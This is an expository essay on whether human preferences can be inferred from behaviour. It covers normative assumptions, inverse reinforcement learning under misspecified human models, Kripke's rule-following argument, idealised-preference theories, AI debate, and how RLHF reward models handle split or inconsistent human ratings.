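Hardly anyone believes in the odd preference, though. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about each other that they didn't learn from observation, and call these *normative assumptions*. The post *Normative assumptions* defines them as assumptions that distinguish between two pairs of planner and reward function that produce the same behaviour. No observation can confirm or refute such an assumption, so the post treats it as part of the definition of what a person wants, rather than as a way of discovering what the person wants.

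One such assumption is that people's regrets are accurate. In the post's example, a coin toss gives a man either a sword or an iPhone. He says he is happy when he gets the sword and unhappy when he gets the phone. Let α be how much more he wants the sword than the phone, and β how much he likes saying "happy" rather than "unhappy" in general. Let γ and δ be the extra he gets from saying "happy" after the sword and after the phone. If he is rational, what he says implies that

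β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0

but it implies nothing about α. He might want the phone and simply enjoy complaining about phones. Assuming that his regret is accurate adds α ≥ 0, so he wants the sword at least as much.

Even this leaves room for a perverse planner. He could want the sword, want to lie about it, and fail to lie every time. But suppose he also acts to improve his chances of getting the sword. A planner that is perverse about everything would have made him avoid the sword, so the only perverse planner that still fits is one that is rational about getting things and perverse about talking, which is more complicated. Once an assumption has fixed what he wants, simplicity and further observation become useful again.

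Treating people's recognition of a mistake as evidence of error would be the same kind of assumption. Without that assumption, the Ohio experiment shows only that people choose differently after seeing a screen about their conflicts.

But the assumption can't hold everywhere. A man who thanks a beloved aunt for a present may be lying, and a commenter on the post imagines somebody who regrets every choice, whose regrets would reveal nothing. Listing all the exceptions would bring back the complexity that the assumption was supposed to avoid. A machine that used no other assumption might also try to stop people expressing regret. *Why we need a theory of human values* warns that in extreme and unprecedented situations people's choices, statements and regrets could all conflict, and it would then make little sense to ask which to follow.

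People also share assumptions about what should not matter. A second post with the same main title, *Normative assumptions*, compares three situations in which a buyer changes her offer after hearing a random number, after the seller insults or compliments her in private, or after he does so in front of the whole world. Most people would call the first change a bias and the last a reasonable reaction, with the second somewhere in between, because they think an insult affects something people care about and a random number doesn't. Bernheim and Rangel need the same kind of judgement to decide which features of a choice are ancillary conditions. According to the post, people and cultures would draw these lines differently. A commenter adds that even a money pump proves nothing by itself, because someone might enjoy making the trades.

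People disagree about how much this matters in practice. A commenter on Armstrong's informal version used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and thought this was enough to rule out the perverse planner. He also thought there were plenty of other natural assumptions available. Armstrong answered that ruling out a few absurd explanations is easy, but that a huge number remain. The commenter seems right about the absurd explanations, since it would take only a very weak assumption to rule them out, namely that people mostly avoid what they hate when it is easy to do so. But that assumption would not rule out the odd preference about keyboards, because a woman who pays $38.75 for a keyboard comes to no serious harm.

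Another possibility is to look inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and staying in with a strong hand. She may want to win his money and think, based on the cards, that she will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confident manner, that his hand is better. She takes the same action under opposite rewards. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, as long as the program's labels were accurate. A brain has no labels, so reading Alice's mind would also require assumptions about what its parts represent.

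### Building in particular mistakes

Researchers were already building assumptions about people's mistakes into their models before the theorem. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a woman who has nine days to write a paper. Writing it takes one unit of effort, and finishing earlier is slightly better. A perfectly rational person would write it on the first day or not at all, but this woman waits until the last day.

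They compared two models of her. One assumes that she is rational apart from random noise. After she has waited six days, it gives a high probability that the paper is worth less to her than the effort of writing it. When she finally writes it, the model attributes both the delay and the writing to noise, and its estimate of the paper's value returns to roughly where it started. The other model allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, a strong bias towards the immediate present, and never makes it very likely that she doesn't care. The second model is clearly better here, but the comparison did not include a third in which she loves working against a deadline.

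A model with the wrong goal may even predict behaviour better than one with the right goal. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boredom predicts 99% of her days correctly, so a model with the right goal could do worse if it is slightly wrong about how she pursues it.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that infers a person's goal while allowing for three kinds of mistake. The person may temporarily confuse her goal with a similar one, plan too few steps ahead, or carry out an action she didn't intend. To test the model, the researchers showed people animations of a player in a maze who wanted one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. In one animation, the player wastes a key and can no longer reach the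 red gem. Viewers still thought the player wanted the red gem, and the new model gave the same answer. A standard model with only random errors began to favour the yellow gem, the only one the player could reach without a key. Across all 16 animations, the correlation between the new model's inferences and the average answers of 18 viewers was 0.87. For animations that contained only slips in carrying out a plan, simpler models did slightly better.

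The experiment is good evidence about how people recognise mistakes in others. It can't show that people are right to see those actions as mistakes, because Alanqary and colleagues chose the player's goals and viewers could pick only a gem as the goal. They couldn't answer that the player wanted to get stuck.

### How wrong can the model be?

No model of human mistakes will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that for any set of observed actions, the true human model could be very close to the assumed one and the inferred reward could still be badly wrong. But this requires the person's biases to fall on exactly the actions that the researcher happened to observe.

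Their good result is that under certain conditions

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/k) × error in the human model

where the error in the human model is the average divergence between how the person acts and how the model says someone with her true reward would act. The constant k comes from the main condition, *log-concavity*. Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. The condition fails in some simple navigation problems, but Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy it. In simulations and with real human data, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

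The keyboard example shows why this is plausible. If an analyst ignores anchoring and the woman hears numbers that average 50, the analyst will overestimate the keyboard's value to her by $6.25. If the numbers moved her answer only a tenth of the way toward them, instead of a quarter, the estimate would be off by $2.50, so overlooking a small bias does limited damage.

This doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, however. Hong and colleagues explicitly assume that there is a single true reward function, and that anyone who had the true human model could find it with enough data. They treat whether this assumption holds as a separate question. Their result means that a model close to the truth is good enough, but an analyst can't learn from behaviour alone whether "biased planner" or "odd preference" is the closer model.

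Other results were less encouraging. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which departures from each standard model lead to wrong inferences about a person's reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, concluded that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that a model of perfectly optimal people tolerates no errors, while models with random variation, such as the logistic version of the random utility model, tolerate several kinds. None of the standard models tolerates even a slight error about how actions lead to outcomes or how people discount the future, and the woman with the paper shows how easily a model can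 get discounting wrong.

Hong and colleagues studied the same two kinds of error and were more hopeful. They asked how large the error would be on average when log-concavity holds, whereas the less encouraging results show that large errors are possible. An engineer testing a driving assistant on familiar roads may reasonably rely on the average, but there is more reason to worry about large errors if a machine will act on the inferred reward in unfamiliar situations.

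### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have mostly added assumptions that make inference possible or shown more precisely where it fails. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses people's actions to estimate what they tend to overlook, first in small test problems and then in driving. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the common assumption that a person follows a fixed policy. This matters for someone who is still finding out what she likes, since her early choices may be experiments rather than preferences. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts the assumed level of rationality for each response, instead of discounting every answer to a question that invites bias. An answer that avoids the bias can then keep its weight, though this method still requires someone to decide what counts as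 a bias.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proves that, under several clearly stated conditions, a program can separate the features that should affect people's ratings from those that should not. Two of the conditions are that every rater responds to all the features that should matter, and that no irrelevant feature influences every rater. In effect, the method treats influences shared by all raters as preferences and all others as biases. It would therefore count anchoring as a preference if everyone were subject to it, and count a real taste that only some people have as a bias.

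Economists face a similar problem even when they assume that people plan well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a person's choices as resulting from her rewards, beliefs about what will happen and patience. It points out that choices alone do not determine all three, as economists and computer scientists had shown between 1993 and 2002. Even if her beliefs and patience are known, ten situations with three actions each involve 30 unknown rewards but only 20 independent choice probabilities, so the economist must add ten restrictions. If the rewards are known instead, choices can reveal beliefs, as when a server in a game gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing.

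Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an observer can detect a bias by interfering. Suppose a woman repeatedly chooses between two restaurants, and an observer sees where she goes but not how good the meals are. The first restaurant serves a good meal 50% of the time and the second 70%. She recognises every good meal but mistakes 40% of the bad ones for good. She therefore judges 70% of the first restaurant's meals and 82% of the second's to be good, and behaves exactly like an unbiased woman whose restaurants really do serve good meals at those rates. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can never tell the two women apart just by watching.

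They then consider *confirmation bias*, in which the surer the woman is that a restaurant is good, the more likely she is to mistake a bad meal there for a good one. The observer now arranges for her to have a series of bad meals at her favourite restaurant. An unbiased woman eventually goes elsewhere, while a biased one who is confident enough at the start keeps coming back. With enough bad meals, the observer can make the chance of misclassifying her as small as desired. The test would miss a bias that makes her overlook some good meals but never mistake a bad one, because she would react to a series of bad meals as an unbiased woman would. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether watching alone could ever reveal confirmation bias.

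An observer never has Christiano's complete table, though interfering with someone's experience can fill in part of it. But Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the woman would do after twenty bad meals and still can't tell why. The test works because Biechy and colleagues allow only two explanations, that she judges her meals correctly or that she has confirmation bias. If she kept returning because she was fond of the owner, the test would count her as having confirmation bias.

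## Defining the correct answer as what the person would say under ideal conditions

In some rows of Christiano's imaginary table of responses, the person knows everything relevant about her options and has had years to think about them. Several philosophers and AI researchers have proposed treating what she says in those rows as correct, even if she answers differently in others. An *idealised answer* is the answer she would give under specified better conditions of this kind. An argument the philosopher Saul Kripke published in 1982 helps explain why her ordinary answers can't be used instead.

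### Forgetting to carry

Kripke's argument, which he drew from Wittgenstein, is about arithmetic. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. When somebody asks her for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done so far fits both rules. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125 and doesn't doubt her memory or her arithmetic. He asks what makes it true that she was adding. He admits that his suggestion is wild and no doubt false, but if it is false, some fact about her must make it false.

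One reply is that she would have said 125 if anyone had asked her earlier. On this *dispositional* view, a person means addition by "plus" if she is disposed to answer with the sum. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes. A child who forgets to carry the 1 will say that 68 + 57 is 115, and she may make this mistake every time. If "plus" means whatever function her answers follow, she means a function that gives 115 for 68 and 57, and her answer is correct.

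*The Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (2025) imagines a mad scientist who once scanned a woman called Alice atom by atom. He builds a copy of her from the scan and asks it for 68 + 57, and it answers "125". This shows what Alice would have said in the past, but the sceptic asked what she *should* have said. The same experiment on the child would produce the wrong answer, 115.

The trouble remains if the correct answer is defined as only the most likely one. Suppose the child forgets to carry seven times in ten. Her correct answer is then 115, and the three times she says 125 count as slips. After some practice she forgets only four times in ten, so 125 becomes the correct answer. By this definition her accuracy has fallen from 70% to 60%, though her teacher will think she has improved.

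Equating correct answers with likely ones does the same to preferences, so nobody could have a lasting bias like the airline passenger's.

### Better conditions for adding

Defenders of the dispositional view can reply that only the child's answers under ideal conditions count, and that she would say 125 if she were paying attention and remembered to carry. Kripke's sceptic asks how they would specify these conditions, and he sees a problem with both ways of doing so.

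Defenders of this definition could describe the conditions in purely physical terms, such as a larger brain and a much longer life. They would need something like this anyway, because some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. But nobody knows what a person with such a brain would say. She might go mad, or start following a rule like quus. They could instead say that she would give the sum if she had the means to carry out her intentions. But that is true only if she intends to add, which is what they were trying to establish.

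Remembering to carry has the second problem, because it improves the child's answers only if she is trying to add. Clerks who enciphered messages with a numerical key left out the carry on purpose, so teaching them to remember it would have made their work worse. We have to know whether a person is trying to add or encipher before we can decide whether leaving out the carry is a mistake.

The parallel with preferences holds up to this point. We can't tell which answers are mistakes just from a list of what someone says, or would say, and if we use a phrase like "free of bias", we may be assuming the answer we were trying to find. But preferences seem to differ in three respects.

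First, once it is settled that the child means addition, 125 is correct whatever she or anyone else thinks. Even if it were settled what a woman means by "prefer", we would still have no comparable independent standard for checking which coffee she prefers.

Second, Kripke's main complaint is that a disposition only describes what a person will do, whereas a meaning tells her what she ought to do. As *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism About Rules* (2011) puts the sceptic's point, anyone who has always meant quus ought to answer "5" if she is to use the word as before. A preference makes a weaker demand. A patient who prefers chicken may order fish without breaking any rule, so it is less odd to think of her preference as a disposition, as Guala does. (If the nurse asks which she *prefers*, she does have to say chicken to answer truthfully.)

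Third, some improvements to a person's conditions don't assume which answer is correct. We can tell a woman what the beach and the mountains are like in October without assuming that she prefers either, whereas telling the child to carry assumes that she is adding.

### What she would want if she knew more

Philosophers have used this kind of improvement mostly in theories of what is good for a person. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it, so his present desires are a poor guide to whether eating it would benefit him. On a *full-information account*, what is good for him depends instead on what he would want if he knew what each option would be like. John Stuart Mill had a similar test, in which the better of two things is the one preferred by a person who is fully acquainted with both.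 On these accounts, the informed preference makes something good for a person rather than merely indicating that it is.

Peter Railton's 1986 version defines a person's good as what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed and reasoned without error. In one of his examples, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, even though the informed Lonnie might not be thirsty. Railton did not want an account on which a person's good could have no appeal to her, and Lonnie's reason for taking the advice comes from what he already cares about.

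In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, proposed something more ambitious as a goal for a very powerful machine. The *coherent extrapolated volition* of humanity is what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. In a simple case, a man who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond would want box B if he knew the diamond was there. But making him more the person he wishes he were changes what he wants as well as what he knows. The machine would act on people's extrapolated wishes only where those wishes agreed, and it would also respect their wishes about how to do the extrapolating.

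In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell discuss training AI systems on people's answers to many questions about what is better or worse. They expect some of these answers to be wrong because people are biased, lack expert knowledge or can't do the necessary reasoning. They suggest defining the correct answer as the one a person would give if her biases were pointed out to her, she had all the knowledge in the world, and she could think for as long as she liked. They call this *reflective equilibrium*, but they doubt that it is well defined for real people, and they cite Sugden's criticism of the inner rational agent.

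Since nobody can run this procedure, Irving and Askell try to approximate it with *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which was more truthful and useful. In their example, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The Alaska system objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali system replies that an express service takes only two weeks. In another version, the Alaska system objects that Bali is too hot, and the Bali system replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. The Alaska system then says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but it loses the debate because the month is January.

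Almost every move in these debates corrects a factual claim. Neither system challenges the one statement about what the traveller likes, that she prefers too hot to too cold, and the second debate depends on it. If she had said so only because a heatwave was fresh in her memory, or because a form listed "too hot" first, neither system could have cited an outside authority, such as a passport office, to correct her. Irving and Askell also warn that debate could amplify a judge's weaknesses. Debate may lead a judge to better answers than she could have found alone if she is willing to drop a bias when someone reveals it, but to worse ones if she enjoys hearing it confirmed.

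### A watch that sets the time

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why ideal conditions should matter. A person who wants to know the time has a reason to put a fresh battery in her watch, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a working watch tracks it better. If the time were instead whatever her watch showed, a watch with a flat battery would be as accurate as any other, and she wouldn't have that reason to replace the battery.

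Enoch thinks that anyone who defines a person's good by her idealised desires faces the same difficulty. If information and calm help her to see what is good, something was good before she saw it, and her desires don't make it so. If nothing was good beforehand, her ignorant and hurried desires seem to have as strong a claim to define her good as her informed and calm ones. A theorist might favour the idealised desires because they give more plausible results, but Enoch considers this ad hoc. Many theories could fit the results people find plausible, so a good theory needs some other reason in its favour.

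Enoch also considers an argument from practice. When people are unsure whether they would like something, they try to imagine it more vividly, and they trust their reactions more afterwards. He replies that they do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that there is an independent truth about what is valuable. He concedes that his objection doesn't apply to philosophers who think this belief is confused and offer idealised desires as a replacement for it. Sobel points out that many defenders of full-information accounts have presented their theories in this way.

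Sobel also gives his own reason for idealising. Suppose someone wants to find out which flavour of ice cream she likes best. A careful tester will have her clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, vary the order, and avoid testing while she can still taste toothpaste. The tester can do all this without knowing which flavour ought to win, and can even run the test blind. The precautions do help her discover an independent fact, namely what each flavour tastes like, but that fact doesn't settle which taste is better.

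On Sobel's view, a desire based on a false belief about something is not fully a desire *for* that thing. A woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, without knowing that they are incompatible, wants a marriage that isn't available. Someone who believes that desires determine a person's good therefore has a reason to prefer informed desires, since they are for the real options.

This seems to be a good answer to Enoch. It also shows how to settle details that might look arbitrary. If the woman is choosing an ice cream to follow a curry, the tester should give her the curry first, because the test is meant to show what the ice cream will be like when she eats it. But the argument only justifies giving people a better idea of the options. It doesn't justify making them calmer, more consistent or more like the people they wish they were, except where these changes help them understand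 what they are choosing.

Information alone can't settle many of the disputed answers in preference research. Savage knew every prize and every probability when he chose Gamble 4. The woman who pays more for a keyboard after hearing a high number may know exactly what the keyboard is like. In both cases, the original answer would pass Sobel's test, or at least the test wouldn't show that it was wrong.

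A person also cannot always get an accurate idea of every option. Sobel himself had argued in 1994 that nobody could compare all the first kisses she might have had, because after the first few she would no longer experience the next one as somebody who had never been kissed. The ice-cream tester can vary the order of the flavours and average the results, but this would not work for first kisses, because only one kiss in any order can be the first.

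Using these accounts to mark answers right or wrong can also change the question. A man who has never tasted pineapple and says he prefers melon is telling the truth. Sobel accepts that people can want things they are misinformed about, and his theory is about what benefits them. Counting "melon" as a mistake because the man would say "pineapple" after tasting both replaces the question of what he prefers with the question of what he would prefer. He answered the first question, though the second is often more useful to a person ordering breakfast.

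Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Donald Hubin counts only what a person now wants for its own sake, without appealing to an ideal self. If she is disappointed on getting something, he treats that as a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. Enoch replies that Hubin still has to explain why these desires count and her others don't. Dorsey argues that both sides have overlooked the different roles that idealisation can play in such a theory.

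### Which ideal conditions?

People who accept that better conditions matter still have to say which conditions are better. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, had been sympathetic to defining values by what an idealised self would want, but came to doubt that this definition picks out anything definite. He imagines a version of himself with full information, which would probably need a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, for reasons it can't explain to him. He would rather have a world of happy puppies, but the being tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has understood something precious or has just become alien to him.

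A more ordinary example is a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She would call this brainwashing now, but after reading the novel she would say it had opened her eyes. Full information presumably includes knowing what is in the novel, so by this definition the correct answers are the ones she would give as an egoist, but it is hard to see why she should accept that.

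The order in which she learns things may matter too. Suppose that her view on some question is a number from 0 to 100, that she starts at 50, and that each argument she reads moves her halfway towards its own position. One argument supports 100 and the other supports 0:

| Order of reading | Start | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for 100, then argument for 0 | 50 | 75 | 37.5 |
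| Argument for 0, then argument for 100 | 50 | 25 | 62.5 |

The order in which she reads the two arguments determines which side she ends up on. If she keeps rereading them in turn, her view will keep swinging between about 33 and about 67, depending on which she read last. Someone who gave every argument equal weight would reach the same view in either order. So whether unlimited reflection leads to one answer depends on how the person reflects, and they may reflect badly.

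Carlsmith considers three ways to choose between idealisations, and none satisfies him. One is that facts about the world might make one idealisation the right one. Full information is the natural candidate, but a fully informed person would still have to decide how much weight to give each of the things she cares about. Adding empathy or calmness to the conditions involves a value judgement. Carlsmith asks, for instance, why what a person thinks when calm should count for more than what she thinks when emotional.

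Her present attitudes might instead determine the right procedure. Yudkowsky relies on these when he asks what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. But she may be as undecided about who she wishes to be as she is about anything else. Suppose she wants a colleague to suffer, and also wants not to have that desire. Most people would remove the first desire and keep the second, but both are hers, and Carlsmith asks why the second should have authority over the first. This approach would also make her views about the right procedure infallible, although she might well want to revise them if she saw where they led.

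The person's idealised self might instead choose the idealising procedure, but this is circular, because the procedure determines what her idealised self is like. Her approval is also too weak a test. Someone who now holds the values a procedure taught her will usually approve of it, and a skilled brainwasher can ensure that she does.

So different idealisations may give different answers, and Carlsmith finds no independent way to choose between them. It doesn't follow that all answers are equally good, since he thinks it unlikely that many of his plausible ideal selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats. One could treat the idealisations as Bernheim and Rangel treat a person's conflicting choices, and call an answer mistaken only if every reasonable idealisation rejects it. Yudkowsky's requirement that extrapolated wishes agree is similar. The result would be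 a partial ranking, in which brick-eating might count as a mistake while the light machines and the puppies are left unranked.

Agreement among all reasonable idealisations of a person would be enough to make some answers wrong. But this depends on which idealisations count as reasonable, and a longer list leaves fewer pairs of options ranked. A single eccentric idealisation, such as a version of the person who has come to love bricks, would remove a ranking that all the others agree on.

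Carlsmith concludes that a person's possible selves can advise her without binding her. When a friend was distressed to think that his idealised self might turn out to be a villain, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self even if every idealisation led to it. If Carlsmith is right, some corrections are decisions about what to value from now on. A person who makes one might sincerely say that she had been mistaken, even though there had been nothing for her to be mistaken about.

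### Correcting the corrections

Nesov relied on people's ability to recognise their own mistakes, but their judgment about whether they made a mistake is another answer that may be wrong. The child who checks her sum the same way she first did it will get 115 again and feel reassured. Each further check could test the one before it, but could also be wrong.

Kripke's sceptic raises a similar regress about rules. Someone might try to prove that she means addition by explaining that she puts two heaps of marbles together and counts the result. The sceptic then suggests that by "count" she has always meant a different operation, *quount*. Carlsmith runs into the regress when he tries to specify an ideal procedure. He imagines ten copies of himself thinking about a question for a thousand years, then wonders why the procedure shouldn't use a hundred copies and a billion years, with more copies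 to check each step.

Anyone who relies on people's corrections has to decide which answer to treat as final, and the simplest choice is the person's latest answer. It is easy to identify, and it leaves the decision to her. A nurse who asks what a patient wants tonight doesn't need to know whether the patient will regret it in ten years. But the rule gives a lot of influence to whoever spoke to the person last. It also means that her current answer can never be a mistake. If Savage had gone back to Gamble 4 after publishing his book, his earlier correction would count as the error under this rule.

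Another possibility is to stop at an answer that survives further reflection. To compare this with using her latest answer, we can assume that the question has a correct answer and that the woman starts with an even chance of giving it. We also assume that each time she reconsiders, she corrects a wrong answer 60% of the time and abandons a right one 10% of the time.

| Times reconsidered | Chance that her latest answer is right | Chance that an answer she has never changed is right |
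|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 69% |
| 3 | 85% | 92% |
| 5 | 86% | 98% |

Her latest answer never becomes more than about 86% likely to be right, however often she reconsiders, because she keeps changing some right answers to wrong ones. An original answer that she has kept through five reviews is much more likely to be right. However, she keeps only about 30% of her original answers that long, so she has no such answer for the other questions.

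These figures depend on her being more likely to catch a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. If she never catches a wrong answer, as the child never does, and still spoils a right one 10% of the time, an answer that survives five reviews has only a 37% chance of being right. A researcher can measure both rates for sums, but to measure them for preferences, the researcher would first have to know the correct answers. So the table can show only that surviving reflection would be good evidence that an answer is correct if reflection worked in a certain way, not that surviving reflection makes an answer correct.

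The reviews also need to differ from one another. A woman who has kept her answer after hearing the best case against it, on a different day and from somebody she trusts, has tested it more thoroughly than one who has asked herself the same question five times. One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested idealising in small steps, with the person approving each step before taking the next, and Carlsmith agreed that this seemed reasonable. This method would probably have stopped her before the egoist novel, but a long series of steps she found acceptable could still lead her to a view she would have rejected at the start.

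The regress stops completely only at a standard outside the person. The child's teacher settles the sum by counting out 125 marbles, rather than asking her to reflect until she is satisfied. Kripke's solution, which he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, similarly relies on other people. A community says that someone means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and corrects her when they don't. This suits arithmetic, where people agree, but not preferences, since someone who prefers coffee isn't wrong just because her neighbours like tea.

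Outside standards do apply to many of the beliefs behind an answer. A passenger can measure the legroom, and a traveller can ring the passport office. When a check like this changes an answer, there is little reason to worry about a regress or about Enoch's watch, since the facts were there before anyone checked.

The remaining question is how much the person cares about the legroom. If we use someone else's standard to decide that too, the answer may be good for her, but it no longer reflects her preference. A dietitian could decide which dinner is best for the patient's heart, and would probably be right more often than the patient, but then the nurse would have no reason to ask the patient which dinner she prefers.

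## Human ratings used to train language models

A company that trains a language model on people's ratings has thousands of answers, often from people it can't ask again, and must turn them into one measure of how good a reply is. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe its three steps in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. First, people see two replies to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Next, a neural network called the *reward model* learns from these comparisons to score any reply. The company then trains the language model to write replies that score highly.

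### What the reward model learns from a split vote

The reward model usually relies on the logistic version of the random utility model, with rewards in place of utilities and b set to 1. Training adjusts the network to make the comparisons people made as probable as possible. Suppose ten raters compare replies A and B, and seven prefer A. Training then minimises

loss = −7 × ln P − 3 × ln(1 − P)

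where P is the model's probability that a rater chooses A. The loss is lowest when P is 0.7, which puts A's reward 0.85 above B's. (In practice the network learns from many prompts at once, so other comparisons can push the gap up or down.)

The woman who said A seven times in ten had the same gap, but here the ten answers come from ten people. The calculation uses only the count, so very different groups of raters produce the same result:

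| Why three raters said B | Gap the model learns | What would suit the raters |
|---|---|---|
| All ten prefer A, and three pressed the wrong key | 0.85 | A for everyone |
| Seven prefer A, and three firmly prefer B | 0.85 | A for seven people, B for three |
| Four prefer A, and six had no view and guessed, three each way | 0.85 | A for four people, either reply for the rest |

Conitzer and colleagues point out that RLHF methods assume a single true reward, which people's preferences reflect "up to noise". Under that assumption, when three of ten raters firmly prefer B, their answers are random errors about a value that all ten share. The formula also leaves out how much people care. If A is a joke that seven people find mildly funny (worth 1 to each) and three find deeply hurtful (worth −5 to each), the total is −8, but the model still learns a gap of 0.85 in favour of A.

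A group's answers may fit no set of rewards even if nobody makes a mistake. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, each of 23 voters has a consistent ranking of three options. Twelve prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle, like the answers of the woman with three flats. A reward model trained on all these comparisons would rank C first, B second and A last. It would predict that about 51% of voters prefer C to B, although only 43% do, and the formula can account for the difference only as noise.

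Many datasets don't record how annotators' votes were split. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, note that the major public preference datasets either use a single annotator or combine several people's answers into one consensus label. If the dataset records only that A won, the loss is −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gives to A being preferred. This loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores for A and B grows, so a vote of six to four has the same effect on training as a vote of ten to none. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but that doesn't tell them why people disagreed either.

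### Do the raters have preferences?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should find out whether ratings are preferences at all before they decide how to combine them. They place ratings on a spectrum, from those that reveal nothing about what the rater values to those that reveal a great deal:

| Kind of rating | Where it comes from | What to do with it |
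|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstands the task or isn't paying attention | Improve the task or screen the raters |
| Constructed preference | The rater works out a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though perhaps not a fully settled one | Train on it |

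They suggest placing a rating on the spectrum by checking whether the person gives the same answer later, when the wording changes, and when the two replies appear in the opposite order. They would also check whether her answers to different questions about the same value fit together. None of these checks would reveal that one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while her colleague always takes it to mean "comforting", because each would be consistently answering a different question.

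Ghafouri and colleagues applied two of the checks to existing data. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for language models' replies, they found 44 cases in which one person scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. For the prompt "Hello", one rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100.

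The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The classification also depends on whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the reply. They couldn't for greetings and thanks, so they counted all 18 inconsistencies over such small talk as non-attitudes. But the rater may have been comparing the greeting with another model's or scoring the conversation as a whole, in which case her 10 expressed a real opinion, though perhaps not about the greeting.

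The other check used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they judged to ask for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points.

One of these pairs is about how to look for weaknesses in an app by taking it apart. About 22% of raters scored its two versions more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost the same (48 and 49), so the differences look like noise. Another pair is about how to run a nuclear reactor dangerously. About 24% of raters gave its two versions very different scores, and the averages were 80 and 65. If the two versions are equivalent, the wording biased the group as a whole. However, a single researcher decided which prompts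 were equivalent. The version with the higher average is about overriding a reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and the other is about maximising its power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Some raters may have thought the first request more sinister.

### Removing the less consistent raters

The same paper's abstract gives two figures for the effect of filtering raters that its appendix does not support as stated. According to the abstract, removing the most inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points in 100.

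Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median on a measure of inconsistency, and the more consistent half gave ratings 13.19 points higher on average. If the halves are the same size, the overall average is midway between theirs, so removing the less consistent half would raise it by about 6.6 points, half that difference.

To get verdicts, the researchers simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half of raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11 (7%). These add up to 28, or 18.7%, which may be where the abstract's figure comes from. If so, 11 of the 28 changes come from removing the consistent raters.

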